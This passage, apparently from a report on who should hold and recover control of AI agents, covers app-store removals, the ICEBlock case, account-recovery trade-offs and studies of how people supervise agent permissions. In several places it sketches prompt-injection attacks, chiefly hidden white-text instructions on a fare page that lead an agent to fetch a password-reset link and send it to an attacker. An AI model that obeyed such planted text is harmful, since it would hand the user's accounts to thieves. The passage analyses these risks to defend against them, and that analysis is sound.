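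Figures from Play Protect better show what a platform can do without owning the store, because its scanner checks apps wherever they come from. A user can have this protection and use another store. Play Protect's fraud protection covers over 2.8 billion devices and stopped 266 million attempts to install 872,000 harmful apps, according to TechSpot. That is one blocked attempt for every ten or eleven devices. Some of these will have been repeated attempts by the same person, and Google decided which apps were harmful.

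### Removals, appeals and government demands

Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025. It cited fraud for 90,608 of them and design rules for 72,271. Most of the design removals were part of a clean-up of outdated apps. Developers filed 26,305 appeals and Apple restored 423 apps, a success rate of 1.6%. The rate was the same in 2024, when Apple restored 421 apps after 26,224 appeals, according to AppleInsider.

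Apple says most of the appeals concern apps it removed for fraud or illegality. That may well be right, but Apple would also reverse few removals if it reviewed appeals badly. An outside reviewer would have to check a random sample of the refused appeals to tell whether it does. European law already requires Apple to run a separate complaint system for businesses. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists only 48 complaints between July 2024 and July 2025, which took about four days each.

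Google seems to reinstate more developer accounts than Apple. Using both companies' reports, the VPN company Surfshark (2026) found that Google closed about 126,000 developer accounts in 2025 and reinstated over 12,500, up from about 1,500 the year before. Apple closed 193,000 and reinstated nearly 500. Google's own figure of 80,000 bans probably covers only accounts that tried to publish harmful apps. If most of the accounts Google reinstated in 2025 had been closed that year, it reversed about a tenth of its closures. An agent provider with a similar error rate would cut off many people who had done nothing wrong.

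Governments also use the stores' power to remove apps. In 2025, Apple removed 2,045 apps at governments' demand, each only in the country that demanded it. Russia accounted for 1,213 of them, up from seven in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 171 in 2024, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) puts China's 2024 total at 1,307, which fell to 196 in 2025. Such large swings presumably reflect what governments wanted more than how dangerous the apps were.

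The 2025 list shows 39 removals for the United States. According to a footnote, all 39 were apps from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, so the figure leaves out the best-known American case of the year. A US law had barred Apple from distributing the ByteDance apps, which returned in February 2025.

### The removal of ICEBlock

ICEBlock let people report where they had seen agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and alerted other users nearby. The fullest account of its removal is the *Amended Complaint* (2026) that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and other lawyers filed for the developer, Joshua Aaron. It presents Aaron's side of the case, but it reproduces Apple's messages.

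Aaron submitted ICEBlock in February 2025. Apple first rejected it, then questioned him in messages and video calls that included its lawyers, and approved it in April after about five weeks. The app had around 20,000 users in late June, when CNN ran a story about it. By October, more than a million people had signed up.

Senior officials criticized the app as soon as CNN's story ran, and more strongly after a deadly shooting at an ICE office in Dallas in September. On 2 October, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her office had demanded that Apple remove it. She said the app "is designed to put ICE agents at risk just for doing their jobs", as Fortune (2025) reported. Apple removed it the same day. Aaron maintains that the app helped keep people safe and that nobody has produced evidence linking it to an attack.

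In its message to Aaron, Apple cited a guideline against defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content. It said information from law enforcement showed that people could use the app to harm officers. The guideline sets a stricter test, whether an app is *likely* to harm the people it targets. Aaron replied that nothing in the app had changed since its approval. The next day, Apple repeated its reason without telling him what the information was.

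After Apple removed ICEBlock from the App Store, existing users kept the app but couldn't download it again or restore it from a backup. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, pointed out that the removal would eventually end the service, since it had no website or Android version and installed copies would get no updates. He compared it with HKmap Live, an app for following police during the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Apple removed that app too, but people could still add its website to their home screens.

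The complaint suggests that Apple had never before removed an American app because the US government demanded it. But Tsai describes a close precedent from 2011, when Apple defended apps that showed drink-driving checkpoints, then banned them after senators pressured it.

Aaron's case was still undecided in mid-November 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, the government argues that he can't show its criticism caused the removal, because Apple had its own reasons to moderate content. In a similar case, now over, Apple had removed Eyes Up, an archive of videos of ICE operations, and rejected the developer's appeal. Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reports that a judge ruled in April 2026 that the government's "thinly veiled threats" probably violated the First Amendment, and that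 the government agreed in November to a permanent ban on such pressure.

The ruling binds the government but doesn't oblige Apple to restore anything. The law blog post *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that reinstatement remains Apple's editorial decision, so the developer could win in court and still not get back into the App Store. He had a website and a Google Play listing throughout, so his users had alternatives.

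An agent provider would face the same kind of pressure, and the effects would be quicker. ICEBlock's existing users lost updates but could still open the app. A hosted agent runs on the provider's computers, so it would stop working as soon as the provider withdrew it.

### What courts made of the security argument

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple and Google in August 2020 over their control of app distribution and payments. Both companies argued that their restrictions protected users.

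In Epic v. Apple (2021), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that human review of apps helps keep iPhones secure, particularly against apps that trick people instead of breaking into the phone. Epic's experts had argued that an iPhone's security comes mainly from the operating system, which confines each app to its own area of the phone, and that human review adds little. The judge also accepted security as a genuine reason for Apple's rules.

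But she also found that review doesn't depend much on who distributes the app, since Apple could examine an app and return it to the developer to sell elsewhere. Epic still lost on this point, and the appeals court upheld the result in 2023, partly because Epic hadn't shown how Apple would be paid for reviewing apps that other stores sold. The appeals court also thought that people who preferred an open system could buy an Android phone. The case is decent evidence that human review makes phones safer, but much weaker evidence that safety requires a single store.

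Google lost before a jury in December 2023. A jury doesn't explain its verdict, so the case produced no comparable finding about how much the restrictions reduced malware. Google's system was already more open than Apple's, and much of the evidence concerned payments and contracts that discouraged rival stores. In October 2024, Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play for three years and let them offer Play's apps. Google may still screen those stores for security, but no more strictly than it screens Play, and it must prove the measures are necessary. An appeals court upheld the order in July 2025. That November, Epic and Google jointly proposed replacing parts of it with lower fees and an easier way to install registered stores.

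The order against Apple is narrower, requiring it to let US developers direct customers to other ways of paying but not to admit other stores. Apple responded by charging a 27% commission on purchases made through outside links. In April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt and barred any commission on those purchases. The appeals court upheld the contempt finding but allowed Apple to seek some commission. In August 2026, the Supreme Court paused the dispute for about 24 hours. When the pause expired, Apple proposed a 15% commission, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*.

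### Control beyond the store

Google was extending its control over who may write Android software while the courts were loosening its hold on distribution. Its verification rules require developers to prove their identity to Google even if they never use Play. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026. They will apply worldwide from January 2027, and *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they will eventually cover apps from any source.

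People can still install unverified apps, or "sideload" them, but Simons (2026), in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, describes a long series of steps that includes a 24-hour wait. The wait makes sense as a defense against a common fraud in which a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank and talks them through installing a malicious app, because it gives the victim time to call the real bank. TechSpot also reports that students and hobbyists will be able to distribute apps on a limited scale without full verification.

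Opponents describe the rules more starkly. Keep Android Open's campaign page, *Your phone is about to stop being yours*, warns that Google will block every unregistered developer's app "with no opt-out". That is wrong if the route Simons describes works as reported. The campaign has a stronger point about identity. The developer of an app like ICEBlock would have to give Google a government ID or accept that most people won't wait a day to install it. A government could then demand that Google hand over a registered developer's name as well as remove the app.

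Verification establishes who wrote an app but not what the app does. Whether that helps depends on how consistently developers behave. Kotzias and colleagues found that 86% of signing keys had signed no unwanted apps, 13% had signed only unwanted apps, and 1% had signed both kinds. Blocking a developer of unwanted apps would therefore stop many such apps, provided the developer couldn't come back under another name. Google Play's registration hadn't fully prevented this in 2019, when one company whose apps were often flagged by antivirus programs was publishing through at least six Play accounts.

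The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, has required Apple since March 2024 to allow other app stores on iPhones. The law also permits security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and Apple uses this provision to check and sign every app, including those it doesn't sell. Apple can therefore still prevent an app from running, even one from another store.

Similar disputes have reached AI assistants. Meta barred general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business interface from 15 January 2026, which left its own assistant without rivals there. Meta argued that the chatbots strained a system it had built for customer service. Regulators responded under ordinary competition law instead of the Digital Markets Act. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban, and the European Commission warned in February 2026 that it intended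 to do something similar. In March, Meta offered to admit rival chatbots in Europe for a fee. A high enough fee would have the same effect as the ban, which is the hold-up problem in Zhang and Xu's model.

On Android, the dispute concerns the operating system itself. Google's assistant, Gemini, can use features that other companies' assistants can't use, or can't use as well. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act to specify how Google must share these features with rival AI services. This matters for custody because a traveller who prefers another company's agent gains little if only Google's can act inside the airline's app. But an assistant with this access can read messages and press buttons in other apps, so there is a real security reason to be careful about which assistants get it. Requiring Google to publish the security test and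 apply it to Gemini too would make it harder to use security as a pretext for excluding rivals.

### What review can establish about an agent

App review works best when the app people run matches the one the reviewer examined, but the match has never been exact. Apple approved a version of Fortnite containing a hidden Epic payment option, which Epic switched on from its servers in August 2020. CamScanner, a popular app on Google Play, began carrying the Necro malware, which CamScanner's developers blamed on another company's advertising component. Kotzias and colleagues found Necro on 680,000 of the phones they studied, more than any other malware.

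In both cases, somebody had to add or activate the bad behaviour. An agent can misbehave after a prompt injection even if its software is exactly what the reviewer approved.

Testing an agent on sample attacks before approval gives limited assurance because it can miss rare failures that would occur many times in use. Suppose an agent obeys one in every 1,000 planted instructions. A reviewer who tries 1,000 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no failures (0.999^1,000). If the agent then reads a million planted instructions in use, it will obey about 1,000. Real attackers would succeed more often, since they can keep trying until they find wording that works and then put it on thousands of pages.

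Review is more useful for the ordinary software around the model. A reviewer or certifier can check whether that software blocks payments to unknown recipients, whatever the model outputs. Agent add-ons are closer to conventional apps, so a store can screen them in much the same way. However, some malicious add-ons consist of written instructions and contain no suspicious code.

The developer's identity is also less useful for judging an agent than for judging an app. Most signing keys in the 2019 data had signed either only clean apps or only unwanted ones, but an agent from an honest developer can still follow malicious instructions on a web page. Knowing who the developer is helps mainly after something goes wrong, when someone has to fix the fault or pay for the damage.

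Updates make approval even less meaningful. Apple reported an average of 46.6 billion automatic app updates and 0.7 billion manual ones per week in 2025, so users actively chose fewer than 2% of them. Apple's reviewers do see new versions of an app, but a provider can replace the model behind a hosted agent on its own servers without the store or the user necessarily noticing.

Intervention after release is therefore the power that carries over best. Once a provider has seen an attack on one of its agents, it can block that attack on all of them. A company can also offer this kind of protection without running the agents. Play Protect, for example, scans apps from other stores and sometimes only warns the user. A similar scanner could warn people who host their own agents about a dangerous page or add-on and let them decide whether to continue. The company providing it would need access to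 some of what the agent reads, unless the scanner downloaded a list of known attacks and checked for them on the user's machine.

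## Studies of account recovery, where lockout is weighed against takeover

People lose phones and forget passwords, and platforms' security filters sometimes block the wrong person. In each case, someone asks a service for access without the usual proof, and the service can err by locking out the owner or by letting someone else take over the account.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 recovery requests a year, and 1% come from attackers. Its rule stops 95% of the attackers but also 10% of the owners.

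| | Requests | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 990,000 | 891,000 | 99,000 (lockouts) |
| Attackers | 10,000 | 500 (takeovers) | 9,500 |

This rule locks out 198 owners for every account it gives to an attacker. About 91% of the requests it refuses come from owners, because owners make 99% of all requests. A support worker who assumed a refused person was probably a fraudster would usually be wrong.

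A stricter rule might stop 99% of attackers but also 20% of owners. It would prevent 400 of the 500 takeovers but lock out another 99,000 owners, or about 248 for each takeover prevented. That makes sense only if a takeover does at least 248 times as much harm as a lockout, which is plausible for a bank account but not for a newspaper subscription. The share of attackers also depends on the rule, because a weak rule attracts more of them.

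### What counts as proof of ownership

Better evidence of who owns an account can reduce both lockout and takeover. Secret questions, such as a mother's maiden name, are the classic example of bad evidence, which can increase both. In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) studied their use at Google, with data that Google (2015) put at hundreds of millions of questions and answers. The answers were far easier to guess than user-chosen passwords, partly because many users gave false answers. Owners also forgot their answers. In the study, they answered "Favorite food?" correctly 74% of the time after a month but only 47% after a year (Help Net Security, *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*).

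A smaller study from 2009 measured both errors. Acquaintances guessed the answer in 17% of attempts, and 20% of owners had forgotten it within six months. At those rates, the service in the example would have 1,700 takeovers and 198,000 lockouts if its attackers knew their victims as well as acquaintances do. Some attackers could find the answers in public information. In 2008, an attacker got into Sarah Palin's Yahoo account by answering questions about her date of birth and where she met her husband.

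Many services now also ask for a second factor, such as a code from an app on the owner's phone. In *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the owner loses it. They opened accounts on 71 websites, switched on the second factor and came back a week later with only the password and the email account. If a site had no automatic way to recover the account, they wrote to support that they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet.

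The researchers regained 37 accounts and lost 30, and four sites never answered. For 26 of the 37, access to the email account was enough. This is convenient for an owner, but a thief with the password and the inbox could have offered everything the researchers did. Four sites let them back in immediately, without questions. Two others asked the account's owner to approve the request, but sent that message to the inbox the request had come from.

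The sites that refused recovery weren't necessarily safer for real customers. The researchers lost thirteen accounts because they declined to send the identity documents or bank receipts that the sites wanted, and six more because they had no usable way to contact support, in some cases because free accounts didn't qualify for it. When an account had barely been used, some support staff argued that reopening it would harm nobody, while others argued that nobody would be harmed if its owner lost it. The 42% loss rate probably overstates the risk for established customers, who can use past orders and payments as proof of ownership. The sample also left out sites that required an existing contract, such as banks.

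Passkeys remove some of the weaknesses of passwords. A passkey is a private key, stored on the user's devices, that signs a challenge from the website, so a fake website can't collect the key and use it later. But users still lose devices, and a thief can attack the website's fallback. Amft and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison of twelve recovery methods for FIDO2, the standard behind passkeys, which found that fallbacks such as security questions and backup passwords undermined the purpose of going without passwords.

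Some newer designs use the passkey for recovery. *0xPass* (2026), a protocol for cryptocurrency accounts, splits the user's signing key into shares that reveal nothing without a passkey. An owner who also loses the passkey needs a long passphrase stored somewhere safe, or an identity check. The paper also notes that a user who signs in through a platform can rely on that platform's recovery process. Many people's passkeys sync through an Apple or Google account, so losing that account can lock them out of all the others, and recovering it may restore access.

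### Meta's automated recovery tool

In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI-assisted support tool for account recovery. They gave the tool the name of someone else's account and their own email address, and it sent them a password reset link. These accounts included those of the Obama White House and Chief Master Sergeant John Bentivegna of the US Space Force, according to SecurityWeek.

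Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that the attacks began around 17 April and that Meta notified 20,225 people. Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May, so the attackers took over at most about 460 accounts a day on average. The actual number may be lower because some of the people notified may have used the tool to reset their own passwords.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, maintains that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug elsewhere in the company's code kept the system from comparing the address in the request with the one on file. If so, the case is little evidence on whether a language model is easier to fool than a support worker. It does show that the check has to be in ordinary code, which can refuse unknown addresses however persuasive the attacker is. Similarly, a spending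 limit works better when the booking site enforces it than when it is written in an agent's instructions.

The attackers couldn't get into accounts with a second factor, because the tool reset only the password. Meta switched the tool off the day it found the flaw, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made every affected user prove their identity again. It had to lock out some rightful owners for a while to remove the attackers.

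### Owners whom Apple and Google locked out

In late 2025, Apple disabled an account that Paris Buttfield-Addison, an Australian developer and author, had used for about 25 years. He had just tried to redeem a $500 gift card from a large retailer. He wrote on hey.paris (2025) that Apple's support staff wouldn't say why and told him that escalating the case wouldn't change the outcome. One adviser suggested opening a new account, but Buttfield-Addison feared Apple would treat that as evading a ban. Apple's system for submitting documents required him to log in with the disabled account.

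He had backups of his data, but his devices could no longer sync and he couldn't sign back in to iMessage. Apple restored the account on 18 December, after several technology publications had covered the story. An employee in its Executive Relations department told him that the card had apparently been tampered with and that the account "was caught by that". TidBITS's *Compromised Apple Gift Card Leads to Apple Account Lockout* (2025) called for an independent ombudsperson, pointing out that ordinary users can't count on press coverage.

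Google reversed a similar mistake faster. On 28 November 2026, the developer Noah Dunnagan posted that Google had disabled one of his accounts while he was completing an identity check for its coding agent, Antigravity. Millions of people saw the post, and he had the account back within a day. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) quotes Google calling the suspension "a mistake on our part". Google said that systems that look for hijacked accounts had caused the suspension, and that it was unrelated to his use of AI.

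Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze over this one suspicious payment stopped his advertising income and then his YouTube earnings, neither of which was related to the purchase. Sharma points out that Andersen didn't say he had lost his whole Google account.

Software faults can also lock out many people at once. In June 2026, Google wrongly suspended some personal Google Voice accounts for about five hours, then went back to an earlier version of the software and reinstated the accounts (Google, 2026).

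These cases can't show how often wrongful lockouts happen, because the public hears mostly about people with an audience. Google describes false positives as rare, but a company that wrongly suspended only one account in 100,000 each year would still lock out 10,000 people for every billion accounts. Most would have only the appeal form. Delay can also lead to data loss. TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reports that a disabled account may become eligible for deletion after a year, and that some users found files and emails missing when they got their accounts back.

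Google's remedy is to let more people unlock suspended accounts with a code sent by text message, although CyberScoop's *Here's what Google is (and isn't) planning with SMS account verification* reports that the company was phasing out such codes for ordinary two-step sign-in. The two checks may serve different purposes. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* says that the phone number used to unlock a feature doesn't have to belong to the account. If the same is true for suspended accounts, the code helps show that a person with a phone is asking, which makes it expensive to run thousands of fake accounts, but it would do little to show that this person is the owner.

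### Guardians and split keys

An owner can avoid relying on one company by dividing the power to recover among several people, usually called guardians or trustees. Each guardian gets a share of the key, and recovery requires a minimum number of shares.

Shamir's secret sharing, the usual method, encodes the secret key in a curve. To let any three of five guardians recover the key, the software picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each guardian one point on it. Three points determine the parabola, so any three guardians can together calculate where it crosses the axis. Two guardians learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through their two points.

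Suppose each guardian is reachable with probability 0.9 when the owner needs help, and an attacker can corrupt each with probability 0.05. If the guardians are independent, the chance that at least three are reachable is

```
10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991
```

The same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives a probability of about 0.0012 that an attacker can corrupt at least three. Raising the threshold reduces the risk of takeover but increases the risk of lockout.

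| Guardians needed, of five | Owner recovers | Attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Real products set different thresholds. Mishra, Colombo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Recovery and Metadata Privacy in Social Vault Recovery with Apollo*, list Apple's recovery contacts as one of five and HTC's Exodus phone as three of five, while the wallets Argent and Loopring require a majority. By the table's numbers, Apple's threshold would be reckless if a contact's help were enough by itself, so its security depends heavily on what else Apple checks.

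The figures in the table are too optimistic because guardians are seldom independent. People choose relatives and close friends, who often know each other. Mishra and colleagues warn that after a falling-out, one former friend could turn the others against the owner. A 1% chance of an event that corrupts all five guardians would raise an attacker's chance of success under three-of-five from 0.12% to about 1.1%. If all five use the same email company, a flaw in its recovery process could also compromise them all, and an outage could make them all unreachable.

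Owners also forget whom they chose. In a 2009 laboratory study, 17 of 19 participants recovered access through trusted people, but some couldn't remember who those people were. The study was small and took place under good conditions, and evidence from ordinary use is scarce. Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 77 systems for recovering cryptographic keys and found only three user studies among them.

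Mishra and colleagues built Apollo for an owner who has forgotten everything, including that the vault exists. It gives every contact a share, but only the trustees' shares are real, and nobody can tell which those are. As the owner gets back in touch with people after losing a device, the new device collects their shares and tries combinations until the vault opens. Trying every combination from 30 contacts would take more than 25 hours with ordinary secret sharing. Apollo arranges the shares in two layers, which cuts the time to 0.12 seconds.

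Apollo also makes collusion harder because an attacker doesn't know which contacts matter. In the researchers' tests, an attacker who could get shares from every second contact succeeded less than 0.1% of the time. The design works best if the phone's operating system distributes shares for everyone, because otherwise having the app suggests that someone has a vault. That would make the phone's maker responsible for a system intended to avoid reliance on any one party. Apollo doesn't prevent corrupted trustees from altering their shares.

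### Waiting periods and override keys

A service can delay a doubtful request and warn the owner. Three of the websites Amft and colleagues tested did this, sending several warnings over 3 to 14 days before switching off the second factor.

The service in the first example could make everyone it now refuses wait a week instead. All 99,000 locked-out owners would get back in. If the real owners noticed and objected in 80% of the 9,500 attacks, the other 1,900 attackers would get in, and takeovers would rise from 500 to 2,400. That is about 52 lockouts avoided for each additional takeover, which many services would probably accept. But this depends on owners seeing the warnings, and the three websites sent them to the account's main email address, where a thief with access to the inbox could delete them first.

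The AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky runs on, uses a waiting period to protect users from their own hosts. A user's identity is a permanent identifier, separate from the company that stores their posts. It is controlled by one to five "rotation keys", ranked by priority. Any of them can change the identity, for example by moving it to another host or replacing the keys. Under PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025), a key has 72 hours to cancel a change made by a lower-priority key.

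Suppose the host has one rotation key and the user has a higher-priority one on a USB stick. The host, or someone who has broken into it, moves the identity to another server and removes the user's key from the list of rotation keys. The user signs a new change that starts from the last version they accept. If it reaches the central directory within 72 hours, the directory accepts it and discards the host's version. The directory could refuse the user's change or present the wrong version as current, but it can't forge either party's signature.

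The user doesn't need this key for everyday use, and losing it needn't cause a lockout, because the host can register a replacement and nobody will object. Theft is more serious, because the host's lower-priority key can't cancel what the thief does. The user also has only three days to notice a hostile change, so someone who checks once a week would often be too late.

Few users are likely to have this protection. By default, only the host has a rotation key, according to AT Protocol's recovery guide, which also warns that users with their own key must still trust the host. kevinak.se (2026) argues that most people will never add their own key unless apps make it part of creating an account. Experience with unlimited token approvals on Ethereum supports that view, since most owners accepted whatever the application proposed.

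A similar rule could work for an agent's permissions. The agent provider could change them from day to day, and the traveller could use their own key to reverse any change within a set period, but this would not undo a payment the agent had already made.

### Recovery when an agent can read the mail

A traveller who lets an agent read their inbox may also enable it to take over their other accounts. Access to the inbox alone was enough to get past a lost second factor on 26 of the sites Amft and colleagues tested, and many services also send password resets by email. An attacker could use white text on a fare page to hide instructions for the agent to request a new password from the airline, open the email and send the attacker the link, and each step would be within the agent's permissions.

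The mail service could prevent this by hiding reset links and codes from agents. The traveller could also prevent it alone, by using a separate recovery address that no agent can read. But people rarely check such an address, so a warning sent there during a waiting period might go unseen. It would be safer for services to send reset links only to the separate address and warnings to both. An agent that sorts the main inbox might file the warning as routine, though a well-designed one could alert the owner before they would have found it themselves.

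Agents also make lockouts more disruptive. Losing an email account for a day is mostly an inconvenience for a person, but an agent that signs in everywhere through that account may stop working with the airline, the bank and the calendar at once. Hosting the agent at home doesn't help if it still signs in through Google. AI companies also suspend subscribers for their own reasons. After Dunnagan's post, some developers proposed using throwaway accounts to try Google's models. That limits the damage from a ban but may make one more likely. Dunnagan's account was itself a secondary one, and TechSpot reports that Google had flagged it as one of several that a bot had created or used.

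The simplest protection is to give each important service its own login and a recovery method that doesn't depend on the platform account. The user then has more credentials to look after and more chances to lose one, but a single suspension no longer cuts off access to every service.

Recovering an account doesn't by itself remove a thief's access. During an hour inside the traveller's account, a thief could connect their own agent through OAuth. That agent's refresh token works without the password, so if the airline only changes the password, the agent can keep using the account. The thief could also have given the traveller's agent false preferences or standing instructions, which are hard to find when users can't inspect the agent's memories one by one.

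Becerra Sanchez and colleagues distinguish systems that restore the old secret from those that restore control by replacing it. If a traveller restores an old key from a backup, anyone who copied that key still has it. A new key shuts them out if services stop accepting the old one. Their review found that systems vary in how well they handle what should happen after recovery.

After a suspected takeover, the airline should therefore cancel every token and queued action, then show the owner a dated list of the old permissions to approve again. Doing this after every forgotten password would be excessive, and people asked to approve fifteen permissions at once would probably do so without reading them. The airline often can't tell a takeover from a forgotten password, so a reasonable default is to suspend permissions to spend money, send messages or read mail until the owner confirms them,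 and leave harmless ones, such as checking a flight's status, in force.

Recovery could also return powers in stages. In the first example, the service could let everyone it admits see their bookings immediately but make them wait three days before an agent can buy anything. The 500 successful attackers would still learn people's travel plans, but they would have to go unnoticed for three days before they could spend money through the agent. The 891,000 admitted owners would also have to wait, which would be hardest on a traveller who loses a phone on the way to the airport and needs to rebook that afternoon. An airline could make an exception for someone who shows a passport at its desk, but an agent provider that exists only online couldn't check a passport in person.

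## Experiments and usage logs on how people supervise agent permissions

Many of the safeguards described so far work only if a person reads a request and refuses it when it is wrong. A traveller using SUDP has to notice that a payment goes to a stranger, and the owner of a recovered account has to spot the thief's agent in a list of old permissions. This vigilance matters most under self-custody, where there may be no company to catch what the user misses.

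Early evidence comes from Android phones, which in 2012 showed people an app's permissions once, before installation. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that year that 17% of users paid attention to the list, and that only 3% of those surveyed could correctly answer three questions about what permissions allowed. Phones now ask the user when an app first requests access to something, such as their location. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that this works poorly for agents, because one task may need many pieces of data, each with its own request.

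### Excessive requests in controlled studies

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant said which data they thought certain tasks required, then answered 20 questions about sharing it. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need. When participants mistakenly thought such data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. When they recognised that it was unnecessary, they still shared it about 38% of the time.

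Participants were more cautious with sensitive data, and withheld their social security number in 46% of the cases where the task required it. People in everyday use may well be less careful, because the researchers had started by asking participants about their privacy concerns and had warned them that the assistant might ask for too much.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested actions as well as data. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. These included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

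One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model passed to them. The third group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Every action | Model filters first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
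| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive requests approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions later. Participants in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

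The group with written rules saw an excessive request only if the rule for it was "ask", which makes the approval rates hard to compare. But even if every excessive action they weren't asked about counts as a refusal, they approved 133 of 245 (54%), compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Perhaps having written rules made people less suspicious of the requests that still reached them. However, Yan assigned some later participants to this group instead of randomizing them, and its difference from the group with the model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

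Some approvals were probably sensible. At least 84% of each group approved calling the airport to confirm the flight, which was one of the seven actions. Across the other six, the approval rates were 32%, 40% and 61%.

Fatigue probably doesn't explain these results, because participants who saw every action made only 18 decisions and spent about eight seconds on each, enough to read a short description. Many of them apparently read the request and agreed to it because it seemed helpful. A strict spending limit would have helped, but better filtering would not, because the filtering model had already sent people all seven excessive actions and they still approved almost half.

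### Programs that predict the user's answer

Wu and colleagues also built a program that predicts what a user would decide. It gives a language model the user's earlier decisions, background and attitude to privacy, along with the choices of people who have decided similarly. The program was right 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of requests the user would have refused and refused 14.8% of those the user would have allowed. On the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time.

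Users allowed 69% of the requests in the test data, so a program that approved every request would have been 69% accurate. Without any history of the user's decisions, the predictor was 66.9% accurate, but it approved only 31% of the unwanted requests. A history of one to four tasks raised the predictor's accuracy to 77.7%.

These figures probably overstate how well the predictor works. The researchers tested it only on answers of "always" or "never" and left out those where users wanted the assistant to ask again, which were presumably the harder cases. The predictor is also designed to match the user's choices, so if a user overshares, the assistant would too.

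Predicting a user's decisions by comparing them with other people's requires collecting many people's decisions, which favours a platform. But the comparison improves accuracy only slightly. A version of the predictor that used only the user's own history was right 84.4% of the time, with 17.9% false grants. A user who hosts an agent could therefore run a similar predictor privately and lose little accuracy.

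Fixed rules can take precedence over predictions. Janus, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, applies the user's rules first and passes only the remaining requests to an assistant, which can consult the user. But software has to identify which actions a rule covers. Yan built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their descriptions, and found that a "never" rule enforced with it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed.

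### What the logs of coding agents record

Usage logs cover far more people than experiments do, but most of those people are programmers. The most complete figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It can run commands on the user's own computer, while the model runs on Anthropic's or a cloud company's servers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This is some evidence that people pay more attention to larger decisions, although a user may reject a plan because it is bad engineering rather than because it is dangerous.

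Many users had also reduced the number of permission requests they saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's staff also let the company's coding agent, Codex, run every command beginning with "python". Such rules resemble the unlimited token approvals on Ethereum.

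People seem to give agents more autonomy as they gain experience using them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

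The reasons for interrupting only partly support that interpretation. The most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17%). An experienced user may interrupt because they know how the code should look, without paying attention to which files the agent can read. The comparison may also partly reflect dropout, since people who dislike giving an agent freedom may give up on it long before their 750th session.

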